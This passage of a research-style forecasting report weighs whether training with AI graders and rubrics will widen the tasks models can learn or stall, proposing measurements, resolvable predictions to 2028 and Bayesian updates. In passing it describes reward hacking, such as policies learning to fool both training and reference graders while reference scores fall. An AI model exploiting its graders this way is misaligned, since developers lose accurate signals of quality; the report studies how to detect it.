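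The deployment Reed calls for is already happening. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $100 billion in annualized revenue by July 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). But customers must agree to share their data, and their immediate reactions can be as misleading as a grader's scores, because a client may well prefer the memo that sounds most confident.

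Real outcomes are a better signal but arrive slowly. *Sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics* (Quinn, 2026) contrasts code, which returns detailed error messages in milliseconds, with ordering a protein from a laboratory. If a business decision takes three months to show results, a company could deploy ten thousand copies of a model and collect ten thousand results each quarter, but it could act on what it had learned only about eight times by the end of 2028.

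Reed's argument implies that the range of trainable tasks will widen more slowly, not that it will stop widening for good. Reed says superintelligence is possible but will arrive later and in a different way. In each field where companies collect enough real outcomes, they can find and correct their graders' mistakes, so the field's tasks can become trainable. Progress would go field by field, fastest where results come back quickly and the owners of the data are willing to sell. Better graders would still help, but only after someone had compared their verdicts with what actually happened.

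The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan comes closer to predicting a stall. He expects AI to take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving humans with essential work that is hard to formalize. He argues that productivity gains are obvious at once but scientific progress becomes clear only in retrospect, so people optimize for the wrong thing. If so, deployment would produce plenty of data on how many papers an AI system had written and very little on whether they mattered. That wouldn't rule out training on later judgments of the research, but for some research those could take decades to arrive.

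### Whether the forecasters' record applies here

Past forecasts also help in judging how much weight the 2027 dates deserve. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a rapid takeoff in 2027. They considered that year the most likely, although their median dates were later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised the figure to about 75%. They judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

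Most other forecasters made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI. Todd reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were somewhat too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were more bullish than most, but several were still far too low.

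| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue by end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
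| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% (*AI 2027*) | 74.5% |

Four of these five questions are about mathematics or code. A forecasting question needs an answer that everyone will accept on a fixed date, so such questions rarely cover hard-to-judge skills. The AI Futures Project's revisions have relied on similar evidence. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because models were completing longer programming tasks than expected.

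The misses also aren't independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend of the previous year would continue, and many of the forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. A forecaster who guessed wrong would have predicted progress that was too slow on nearly every benchmark, so a long list of misses may reflect only one or two mistakes.

Revenue is the best exception, since customers pay for work that no benchmark measures. But we can't tell from total revenue how much of it comes from programming. Forecasters were also right to expect AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now. The small effect could mean that AI still can't do much hard-to-judge work, but slow adoption would explain it equally well.

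One of Todd's errors bears on hard-to-judge skills. Todd had expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, and gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. Reed and Ord also name abilities that they expect current training to be slow to produce, and Todd's error is a reason to be less confident in such predictions. But the progress that surprised Todd was in mathematics, where experts can check new results much as they check known ones. Forecasters have almost no track record of predicting how quickly models learn to do work that nobody can check.

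## The deciding disagreements and the measurements that track them

Both sides mostly accept the same experiments but disagree about five questions that the experiments leave open. For each question, somebody could publish a measurement that should change before the outcome is obvious.

| Disagreement | Measurement | Favours widening | Favours a stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do graders stay accurate while a policy trains against them? | Training and reference scores over a run | Both keep rising | Reference score falls while training score rises |
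| Can rubrics capture what experts value? | Preferences with and without the rubric | Same winner | Opposite winners |
| Does grading skill rise with general capability? | Graders' accuracy by release date | Steady rise | No rise while other skills improve |
| Can developers train the strongest model without a stronger grader? | How often a model prefers its own output to better human work | Less often with each model | As often as before |
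| Can experts or deployment data fill the gap affordably? | Expert hours per new kind of task | Fewer hours | As many or more |

### Accuracy under training pressure

A developer can check whether a grader stays accurate by having the training grader and a reference grader score the same answers throughout a run. The direction of the reference score matters more than the size of the gap between the two scores, since the reference grader may just be stricter. In *Rubric Dropout*'s medical run on full rubrics, the gap grew from 29 to 44 points while the reference score began to fall. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with a strong grader, the two scores rose together.

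The stall view would gain support if stronger policies fell further from their peak scores when trained against the same grader. So far there is no clear pattern. *Rubric Dropout* trained policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters against GPT-4o-mini. Late in training, their medical scores had fallen 3.5, 4.7 and 3.0 points from their peaks, and their science scores 15.9, 21.6 and 17.1 points. A more relevant test for frontier models would be to upgrade the policy and the grader together and repeat the run on the same prompts. If the reference score peaked later with each generation, or never fell, that would favour widening.

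Measuring a decline from the peak score tends to overstate it, because the peak is partly luck. If the reference score has levelled off and each check has an independent random error of about 1 point, the highest of 20 checks will be about 1.9 points above the true level on average. A flat run will therefore seem to have declined by about that much. An error of this size could explain much of the medical decline but little of the scientific one.

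The reference grader in *Rubric Dropout* costs 20 to 25 times as much per token as the training grader. If a run grades 1,000 answers at every step, having the reference grader score another 1,000 every 20 steps would roughly double the cost of grading. Scoring only 100 would add about a tenth. Frontier developers could afford this and publish the two curves without naming the tasks. Without them, outsiders have to rely on impressions such as Mowshowitz's that GPT-6.2 Astra pursues what an AI grader would rate highly.

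### What the rubric leaves out

When both graders use the same rubric, comparing their scores can't reveal a rubric gap. Judges can look for one by comparing the trained policy's answers with the original model's twice, once with the rubric and once without it:

rubric split = trained policy's win rate with the rubric − its win rate without the rubric

In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong grader, the win rates were 85.8% and at most 21.6%, a split of at least 64 points. A split near zero would mean that judges pick the same winners with or without the rubric. Anyone who trains an open model could publish the split, and a frontier developer could calculate it for each saved version of a policy.

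Another check, which requires no training, is to compare how rubrics distribute their weight. Mahmoud and colleagues' synthetic rubrics gave 8.6% of their weight to correctness and to things an answer should avoid, compared with 22.5% in HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote. Experts therefore seem to penalize faults more than models do when writing rubrics, but they still give most of the weight to what an answer should include. It would be useful to measure the split for a policy trained on the physicians' rubrics, because a large split would suggest that the problem lies in writing lists of criteria and not in who writes them.

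A small split can be falsely reassuring if AI judges miss the same faults with and without the rubric. A large split can reflect bias in the judges, such as a bias against long answers. Having experts make the no-rubric judgments, without knowing which model wrote each answer, would deal with the first problem and reduce the second.

### Grading skill and general capability

Baig and colleagues found no visible improvement from older to newer models on *TASTE*, which tests whether models share safety researchers' preferences between proposals. Anthropic says agreement with people has to be the main measure because the hardest tasks have no other ground truth.

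Research proposals can be checked against results if somebody carries them out, and by that standard models have improved. As part of *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the description of a planned experiment and earlier results from the same project, and asked them to predict the experiment's score. Across 1,173 experiments, prediction errors have shrunk fairly steadily since GPT-4 Turbo. Models have now closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the previous score and the lowest error possible given the random variation between runs. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of it by October 2030 (95% confidence interval October 2029 to December 2031).

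This result is better evidence for the widening view than *TASTE* is for the stall view, because the sample is more than ten times as large and the right answers don't depend on anyone's taste. But it covers small experiments that a program can score quickly, and a model could predict every score correctly without being able to identify which projects are worth doing.

Checking answers against single criteria is too easy to measure further progress well. Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate graders with the majority verdict of a panel of frontier models. GPT-5 matched the panel on 92.6% of medical criteria, and the small open model GPT-OSS-20B matched it on 90.4%. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is larger than GPT-OSS-20B, matched it on only 61.9%, because it wrongly gave credit in 37.1% of its verdicts. Developers can't assume that a bigger model is a better grader, even for simple checks.

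### Training the strongest model without a stronger grader

The developer of the strongest model has to use graders that are no better than that model. Hong found that frontier models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a bad sign for this kind of training. To track this, Epoch could pair each model's work with human work, keep the pairs in which experts judging blind preferred the human version, and report how often the model picked its own. The rate would be zero for a perfect grader and 50% for one that guessed. Without the experts' verdicts the figure would be hard to interpret, because a model that wrote better than people would be right to prefer its own work.

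This preference may do less harm in training than it seems to, because GRPO cancels out a bonus that every answer in a group receives equally. It does harm when the grader marks some answers down for being closer to good human work than the others.

*TasteVal* tests whether models can work without being given a grader. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function and told the models only that a hidden score existed. The table gives each model's efficiency, which is the computing power the best human expert needed to reach a given score divided by the computing power the model needed.

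| Model | Score available | Score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Hiding the score cut both models' efficiency by half or slightly more, though with only four problems neither drop is statistically significant. The experts always had the score, so the second column understates the models' efficiency relative to people. The newer model was eight times as efficient as the older one with the score and about nine times without it, so its advantage didn't depend on having the score.

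Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5 often used public datasets that resembled what it expected the hidden score to measure. Opus 4.5 mostly held out part of its training data, which often predicted the hidden score poorly. A model that can build a good measure of success depends less on a stronger grader, so this result modestly favours widening. However, these tasks had a hidden score and the instructions gave fair hints about it, which nobody can do for a novel or a research agenda.

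A more direct measurement would be the gain from training with a copy of the policy as grader, as a share of the gain from training with a stronger grader. In Aggarwal and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the gain was 3.6 points with the copy and 8.2 with the best grader, a share of 44%. If the widening view is right, this share should rise as models improve. Researchers could test that by repeating the comparison on open models of several sizes, preferably on tasks where experts then judge the work.

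### What expert-written rubrics cost

Figures for total spending on expert-written rubrics are scarce, so outsiders must estimate it from prices. Jaffe and Sherburn's human experts, many of whom had recently worked at leading AI labs, cost $119 an hour. An attempt at one *TasteVal* problem cost $9,123 on average with a human expert in charge and $282 with the best model.

If an expert at that rate needs an hour to write a rubric, a collection as large as Li and colleagues' 110,000 synthetic rubrics would cost about $13 million. That is roughly 0.01% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue of $100 billion in July 2026. But if each of 1,000 kinds of work needed its own collection of that size, the total would be $13 billion, and more if experts had to revise the rubrics as the policy improved. Whether experts are affordable therefore depends much more on how many kinds of work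 one collection can cover than on what the experts charge.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of the trade in expert-written tasks. Kan and colleagues used 14 specialized data companies to produce 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and materials science. The tasks are for testing models, but companies that can supply test tasks can probably supply training tasks too. Kan and colleagues deliberately left out fields such as government and real estate, where they expect frontier models to matter less, and observe that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2. If spending on training follows the same logic, some kinds of work may remain untrainable because nobody pays for the rubrics, even if good rubrics would work.

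Expert hours per new kind of task would be a better guide than total spending to which view is right, and developers or their suppliers could publish them. Total spending would rise if expert-written rubrics worked so well that developers wanted more of them, but it would also rise if synthetic rubrics failed. A fall in expert hours would favour widening, provided that experts judging blind still preferred the trained policy's work. Hours that stayed high while training kept succeeding would point to the middle outcome, in which the range widens only where somebody pays experts. Deployment data could also reduce the hours, so developers would need to report how many real outcomes they had used and how long those took to arrive.

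### How many comparisons a reliable answer takes

Most tests of hard-to-judge skills are too small to detect the changes that matter. For a grader that picks the experts' choice in a share p of n independent pairs, the 95% margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

| Pairs | Margin for a score of 60% |
|---|---|
| 92 | ±10 points |
| 369 | ±5 points |
| 1,024 | ±3 points |
| 2,305 | ±2 points |

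The margin of error for *TASTE* is probably wider than it would be for 92 independent pairs, because its 92 pairs draw on only 50 proposals. On average, each pair shares a proposal with at least five others. If a model's results on pairs that share a proposal had a correlation of just 0.1, the margin would grow to at least 12 points.

Claude Fable 5's top score of about 60% may also reflect luck. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the highest score would average about 60%. Real models make similar choices, so the highest score from luck alone would usually be somewhat lower. More reasoning also improved Fable 5's score when it judged proposals one at a time, from 46% to 58%. That is some evidence of real skill, but both versions of the test used the same pairs.

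The 77% estimate for human researchers is also uncertain. It rests on 85 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about 9 points. If the two estimates are independent, the researchers' lead over Fable 5 could be anywhere from about 4 to 30 points.

Testing two models on the same pairs makes it easier to detect a difference between them, because only the pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. If that happens on 30% of pairs, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point improvement would require about 940 pairs. With 92 pairs, the improvement would have to be about 16 points, nearly the whole gap between Fable 5 and the researchers. *TASTE*'s flat results are therefore compatible with moderate progress in grading.

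*SoundnessBench*, in which Ho and colleagues had models judge 1,099 research proposals, is large enough to measure overall accuracy to within ±3 points. But only 458 of the proposals are unsound, so the margin of error on the share of unsound proposals a model rejects can be as wide as ±4.6 points.

A bigger *TASTE* would not be very expensive. At about one expert hour per pair and Jaffe and Sherburn's rate of $119 an hour, 1,000 pairs would cost around $120,000. Recruiting would be harder, because ten researchers would each have to spend 100 hours on it. The test would also need many more proposals to keep the pairs reasonably independent, and more than ten researchers to avoid measuring just a few people's tastes.

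### How a measurement can stop working

A developer can train on a measurement, deliberately or not. A mild form is using the reference grader to choose between saved versions of a policy, and a stronger form is adding its verdicts to the reward. Either way, a high reference score becomes weaker evidence of quality, and the developer needs a new reference grader. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the *TasteVal* problems secret for a similar reason, and Baig and colleagues provide *TASTE* only on request. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of researchers' judgments, the models often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a researcher liked. Training on *TASTE* could teach the same shortcuts and raise the score without improving research.

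Agreement can also rise because the experts have changed. Suppose a grader agrees with experts 60% of the time. If the experts start consulting a similar model and adopt its verdict in 30% of cases, chosen at random, agreement rises to 0.7 × 60% + 30% = 72%. The grader has not improved, but its score has risen by more than *TASTE*'s margin of error. Experts who label test data therefore need to work without AI, as Jaffe and Sherburn required of the people designing experiments for *TasteVal*. This rule will become harder to enforce, and experts who use AI every day may absorb its preferences even if they don't use it during the test.

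Sometimes the score depends on how researchers assembled the test. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, examined their own pilot of 250 pairs, which three experts had judged. The preferred item usually came first, so always picking the first item would have scored 95.6%. Using a word in the file names would have scored 91.2%. After they randomized the order, all five models tested still got every pair right in the craft categories, so those pairs were too easy to separate good judges from excellent ones. *TASTE* avoids the ordering problem by showing each pair in both orders. This matters because reversing the order changed models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points.

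Tests can also become too easy as models improve. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a related difficulty, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Replacing easy tasks keeps a test useful, but the new scores can't be compared with earlier ones unless researchers also run some older models on the new tasks.

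### Which measurements to watch first

| Rank | Measurement | When it can first change | How easily it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rubric split | During a training run | Not easily, if blind experts judge without the rubric |
| 2 | Training and reference scores | During a training run | Fairly easily, because it misses rubric gaps and shared errors |
| 3 | Preference for own output | When a model is released | Fairly easily, because the bias may cancel out in training |
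| 4 | Accuracy by release date | After several releases | Easily, with small or familiar test sets |
| 5 | Spending on expert-written rubrics | After developers have chosen a method | Very easily, because it can rise under either view |

Training and reference scores are the easiest to track, and a developer can automate the whole comparison. They rank second because they showed no sign of a problem throughout Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong grader, even though the panel judged that the answers were getting worse. The rubric split would have revealed the problem. Frontier developers are likely to use strong graders, so they are the developers these scores are most likely to mislead.

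Accuracy by release date would rank higher if researchers built larger tests and scored them against outcomes, as in Jaffe and Sherburn's prediction test. Outsiders can measure it without access to a developer's training runs, while the two highest-ranked measurements require either that access or a smaller open model, whose results may not carry over to frontier models.

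## Predictions to the end of 2028 that would separate the two views

The two sides need to agree on a threshold and a deadline before a result comes in, because otherwise both could keep their views whatever theson result. Suppose that in 2028 a new model scores 70% on *TASTE*, the test of whether models share safety researchers' preferences between proposals. Someone who expects widening could point to the ten-point rise over the best score in August 2026, while someone who expects a stall could answer that human researchers score about 77%.

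### What makes a prediction resolvable

A prediction is resolvable if people who disagree about AI would still agree on whether it came true. It needs exact wording, a named source for the result, a date, and a rule for what happens if someone changes or cancels the test.

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and said people should stop training them. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss because the number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. But that number could have grown even if software had outperformed radiologists, for example because hospitals were slow to buy it. A prediction about AI graders could go wrong in the same way if it were based on how many companies use them instead of how often experts agree with them.

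Predictions about hard-to-judge work often can't be settled by looking up a figure, so somebody has to judge the outcome. *Long list of AI questions* words many questions in terms of a "resolution council", a panel willing to put effort into a subjective judgment. AI Forecast Ledger uses language models to check its verdicts, which is reasonable for a headcount but would be circular for a question about whether language models are good judges.

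*AI and Its Consequences*, a set of published predictions, shows how to make a subjective question more precise. It gives a 40% chance that an AI system will be able to tell from a video whether a chess player has broken the touch-move rule, which requires players to move a piece they have touched. The system must miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations and give reasonable justifications in more than 90% of ambiguous cases, and people must have had ample opportunity to search for games it gets wrong. That last condition is worth copying in predictions about graders.

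Thresholds can become outdated quickly. In a survey from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. Before the survey closed, METR reported a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

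Tests can also change over time, as the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro does when its problems are updated. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a question about the test's hardest problems. In late 2025, the median expert expected a top score of 14% in 2026, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon reached 33%. Later models may score lower on newer problems, but the question counts the highest score, so the answer can't fall below 33%. According to a comment on the post, the set had only 15 problems, each worth almost 7 percentage points, and GPT-5.2 solved five.

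A fair rule for the next two years would be to use each test as it stood in December 2026. A replacement would count only if some of the 2026 models had also been tested on it, so that the two versions could be compared. If an organization cancelled a test without a comparable replacement, or nobody ran a suitable study, the prediction would be void. Counting it as a failure would favor the stall view only because nobody had measured the result.

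### Existing forecasts and their odds

Public forecasts mostly cover broad milestones or work that is easy to check. The closest question on the forecasting platform Metaculus is *Will a paper with an AI as an author be published*, where 118 forecasters gave a 63% chance that one of three leading machine-learning conferences would publish such a paper before 2028. Epoch's Anson Ho has published odds on several parts of his own job.

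| Question | Forecast | Forecaster and date |
|---|---|---|
| Paper with an AI author at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR before 2028 | 63% | Metaculus, June 2026 |
| First "weakly general" AI system | Median of June 2028 | Metaculus, June 2026 |
| AI writes an article Anson Ho would publish, after two rounds of comments | 5% by end of 2026, 50% by about late 2028 or early 2029 | Epoch AI, February 2026 |
| AI rebuilds a complex interactive website | 10% by end of 2026, 50% by about late 2027 | Epoch AI, February 2026 |
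| AI completes 8-hour software tasks with 80% reliability | Median of 2030 (experts) or 2028 (superforecasters) | Forecasting Research Institute, May 2026 |
| Most of the panel agrees that artificial general intelligence exists | 80% before 2100; median of 2050 if it happens | Forecasting Research Institute, May 2026 |

Anson Ho's forecasts are the most relevant because they compare building a website, which is mostly checkable, with writing an article, which is hard to judge. Ho finds the article easier but expects AI to take about a year longer to learn to write it. One reason is that good writing is hard to measure, so companies can't easily improve AI's writing step by step. Another is that the United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs and only about 350,000 writing jobs, which also pay much less. If AI could build the website on schedule but still couldn't write the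 article years later, that would fit the stall view, although the smaller, lower-paid market for writing would explain it equally well.

The panel's definition of artificial general intelligence also covers hard-to-judge work. The system must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks and at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gives a 25% chance that such a system will arrive by 2039, assuming it ever does. Combined with the 80% chance that it arrives before 2100, that implies roughly a 20% chance by 2039. But these forecasts may not reflect views about graders. Experts could expect a long wait due to costs or the difficulty of automating some occupations.

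*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR's pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that success on month-long, open-ended research projects would change forecasters' expectations, but high scores on RE-Bench, a set of shorter research-engineering tasks, would not. In the study, 8 AI forecasting experts gave a median 20.5% chance that progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, and 10 superforecasters gave a median of 18%. People who agreed that AI had reached a milestone could therefore still disagree widely about what would follow.

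AI forecasters could provide odds on new questions cheaply. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind ten professional forecasters, a difference well within chance. But AI forecasters would be less useful for saying what each view implies, because that requires conditional forecasts, such as the chance that a model matches researchers on *TASTE* if the stall view is right. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. It also notes that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

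### Ten predictions

Two of the predictions below come from published forecasts. The other eight are new to this report and based on published results. The percentages under "Widening" and "Stall" are rough judgments of how likely each event is if that view is right and somebody runs a suitable test.

| Prediction | Value in December 2026 | Threshold | Date | Widening | Stall | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
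| 1. Blind experts prefer rubric-trained models to their starting points | 70.5% for short fiction | At least 60% in three other hard-to-judge fields | End of 2028 | 80% | 20% | Constructed |
| 2. A long run against a strong grader keeps improving | About 450 steps; scores held up, but AI judges without the rubric preferred the original model | 2,000 steps; after step 500, the score gap grows by at most 3 points and experts prefer the final answers | End of 2028 | 75% | 25% | Constructed |
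| 3. A public model matches researchers on *TASTE* | 60% | 77% | End of 2028 | 70% | 25% | Constructed |
| 4. A public model meets Epoch's employee standard on most tasks | None of 11 | 6 of 11, with at least one in each of the five areas | End of 2028 | 75% | 40% | Constructed |
| 5. Unaided graders stop preferring AI-written paper sections | They chose the AI's section 63.5–84.6% of the time | Below 50% for three leading models, where blind experts prefer the original | End of 2028 | 75% | 40% | Constructed |
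| 6. Synthetic rubrics train models as well as expert-written ones | 35.9% against 34.8% on HealthBench, graded by AI | Blind experts choose the synthetic-rubric model's answers at least 45% of the time in three fields | End of 2028 | 65% | 30% | Constructed |
| 7. Stronger policies fall further from their peak against the same grader | No clear pattern from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters | A larger fall at each of four sizes, up to at least 100 billion | End of 2028 | 30% | 55% | Constructed |
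| 8. Models predict the results of small AI experiments | About half the gap to the best possible error closed | 75% closed | End of 2028 | 60% | 45% | Constructed from a published trend |
| 9. AI writes an article Anson Ho would publish | Failed in February | Success after two rounds of comments | End of 2028 | 65% | 35% | Published, about 50% |
| 10. A leading conference publishes a paper with an AI author | Question open in June | Publication | End of 2027 | 70% | 55% | Published, 63% |

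We can learn more from a result when the two percentages are further apart. The conference paper is a poor test because conferences could change their rules on AI authors, and because reviewers might accept an AI's paper for a strong numerical result. Predicting experiments is more relevant, but a program can do the scoring, so models could improve at it without better graders.

Under the stall view, the probability for Epoch's tasks is a fairly high 40% because experts grade only the finished work, not how the model learned to do it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes a separate forecast for software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify, and among those it singles out tasks that need no new ideas. Epoch's results need a similar separation, because success on only the coding and data-analysis tasks would be weak evidence about graders. The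 threshold therefore requires success in every area.

If Epoch drops any of the 11 tasks because models have mastered it, as Hong and colleagues did with basic charts, that task should count as a success. Otherwise the prediction could fail even if a model had mastered most of the original tasks. Hong reports no passes so far, but a new model could pass several tasks at once if it overcame a weakness that makes current models fail all of them, such as not picking out the main findings.

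The threshold counts only pairs in which the paper was published after the graders were trained and experts judging blind preferred the human author's section. Without the first condition, a grader might choose a famous introduction because it recognized it from its training data. The second is needed because AI writing could become better than the published version, in which case a good grader should prefer it.

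The sixth prediction tests the middle outcome, in which training works only where somebody pays experts. Two results together would support it: models trained on expert-written rubrics improve in three new fields, and experts judging blind prefer answers from matched models trained on synthetic rubrics only 30% of the time.

### Experts preferring trained models in new fields

The most direct test of the widening view is to train models on several kinds of hard-to-judge work, such as legal memos, lesson plans and advice to managers, and ask experts in each field whether the work improved. Working blind and without the rubric, the experts would compare the trained model's answers with those from the model before this training and from a copy given equal training on mathematics and code.

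Each field needs at least 500 comparisons. If training had no effect and experts chose at random, the trained model would have about a 10% chance of winning 60% or more of 50 independent comparisons. If 20 teams ran tests this small and published only their successes, readers would see about two apparent improvements due only to chance. With 500 comparisons, chance would almost never produce a 60% win rate. Teams should also register their studies before training, so that readers can count the failures too.

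A lucky result is therefore easy to prevent, but a real preference can still be misleading. Experts may choose the trained model's memos because they are better organized, even if the legal analysis is no better. To detect this, another group could rewrite both memos in the same style and length, without changing the arguments, before the experts compare them.

A weak policy could also win by catching up with a stronger model that wrote its rubrics. For a win to count, the policy should be at least as capable as the models that write the rubrics and grade the answers. Researchers can meet this condition with open models by using copies of the policy for both jobs. Experts could then judge whether the policy improved without help from a stronger model.

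Failure could be misleading if the researchers wrote poor rubrics or stopped too soon. One team's failure in one field would therefore be weak evidence, but failure in all three after several teams had tried would be strong evidence. A strict stall, in which no new kind of task becomes trainable, would make success in three fields almost impossible. Success still has a 20% chance under the stall view because that view also allows for a sharp slowdown, and because experts could prefer the trained models for misleading reasons.

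### A long run against a strong grader

A run of 2,000 steps would be more than four times as long as Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with a strong grader, so the policy would have much longer to find the grader's mistakes. Every 100 steps, the researchers would score the same new answers with both the training grader and the reference grader. The gap between the two scores could grow by at most 3 points out of 100 after step 500. Experts would also have to prefer the final answers to those from step 500, which would show that the extra training had improved the answers.

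If experts didn't have to prefer the final answers to those from step 500, a researcher could pass by making each update so small that the policy hardly changed in 2,000 steps. The policy would have little opportunity to exploit the grader, so the gap would stay flat. But its final answers would be almost the same as those from step 500, so experts would have little reason to prefer them.

A flat gap can also hide a weakness that both graders share. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a policy learned to fool both its training grader and the stronger model used as a reference. Experts should therefore read a random sample of the final answers as well as those the graders scored highest. They should also look for types of answer that the grader overrates, as the chess prediction requires for its video system.

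A growing gap can also mislead. The reference grader may penalise long answers, or the policy may have learned everything it can from the rubric, so that the remaining changes in score are mostly noise. Developers also wouldn't keep the same rubric for 2,000 steps if they noticed it failing. The widening view depends partly on better rubrics, so the rule should let models revise them during the run. Experts could supply a few corrections, but the researchers should report how many hours the experts spent. If the run succeeded only because experts rewrote the rubric every week, it would support the view that expert labour determines how fast the range of trainable tasks widens.

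### A model that matches researchers on TASTE

Baig and colleagues have already built this test, so it is the easiest of the three to run. It also measures the kind of judgment on which newer models have improved least. If a model matched researchers at choosing between proposals, a developer could try using it to train other models to write proposals.

The prediction uses the 77% estimate of human performance instead of the 83% one because the 77% estimate covers the whole test. The prediction also uses the standard set-up, in which the model sees both proposals at once.

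The test has only 92 pairs, so a model could reach the passing score of 71 by luck. A model that would agree with the researchers on 70% of a very large set of pairs has about an 8% chance of getting at least 71 right. If ten such models took the test and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 58%. Models tend to make similar errors, so the real figure would be lower, but developers will release many models before 2029. A passing model should therefore take a new test of at least 500 pairs, where the chance that such a model would score 77% or more is below one in a thousand.

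A developer could also train a model on the test or on the same researchers' opinions. Testing the model on new pairs judged by different researchers would reveal this. If the new researchers agreed with each other less than the original ones did, the threshold should change to match their score.

A failure in 2028 would also be ambiguous, because the labels record what researchers thought in 2026, and some of those opinions will probably turn out to be wrong. Suppose researchers rejected a proposal because they doubted its method would work, and somebody then showed that it did. A model that knew this would choose the proposal and lose a point. Retesting human researchers in 2028 would help, because they would know about the result too.

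A reader of *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* suggests comparing a model's proposals with what later worked. For example, a model trained before anyone had broken a security defence could propose ways to break it, and judges could compare its proposals with the attack that succeeded. This could replace *TASTE* if the researchers' opinions became outdated. But it favours the published solution, even if the model found another that would have worked equally well.

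### How far each result should change a reader's mind

Bayes' theorem says how much to learn from a result. In terms of odds, it is

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result under widening / chance of the result under a stall)

The chance that a model matches the researchers on *TASTE* is 70% under the widening view and 25% under the stall view. A reader who considers the two views equally likely starts with odds of 1 to 1. If a model matches the researchers, the odds in favor of widening become 0.70/0.25, or 2.8 to 1, which is a probability of about 74%. If no model does, the odds become 0.30/0.75, or 0.4 to 1, and the probability falls to about 29%.

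| Belief in widening beforehand | If a model matches researchers | If none does |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 41% | 9% |
| 50% | 74% | 29% |
| 80% | 92% | 62% |

Someone who starts at 80% should still think widening is more likely than not after a failure. *TASTE* alone can't settle the question for people with strong opinions, but it should bring them closer together in some cases. For example, a failure would shrink the gap between a reader at 20% and one at 80% from 60 points to about 52.

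A pass is weaker evidence if a model can pass without really matching the researchers, for example because its developer trained it on similar opinions. Suppose that whenever no model would really match them, there is a 20% chance that one passes anyway. The chance of a pass then rises from 70% to 76% under widening and from 25% to 40% under a stall. A pass would move the evenly split reader only to about 66% confidence in widening. A failure would still move the reader to 29%, because false passes make failures one fifth less likely under both views.

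Some of these results could also share a cause. Two successes would raise a 50% credence in the view they support to about 89% if the second event had the same odds as the *TASTE* result and were independent of it. But a single excellent model could match researchers on *TASTE* and meet Epoch's employee standard for the same reason, such as a large purchase of expert data, and the second success would then add much less evidence. Experiments by different teams on different models would therefore separate the two views better than several tests of one model.

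The two views also leave out middle outcomes, such as slower widening that depends on paid experts. Suppose a reader considers widening, a stall and this middle outcome equally likely, and that the middle outcome implies a 45% chance of a match on *TASTE*. After a match, the probabilities would be 50% for widening, 32% for the middle outcome and 18% for a stall. Without a match, they would be 19%, 34% and 47%. The probability of the middle outcome hardly changes either way, so the comparison of synthetic and expert-written rubrics is a better test of it.

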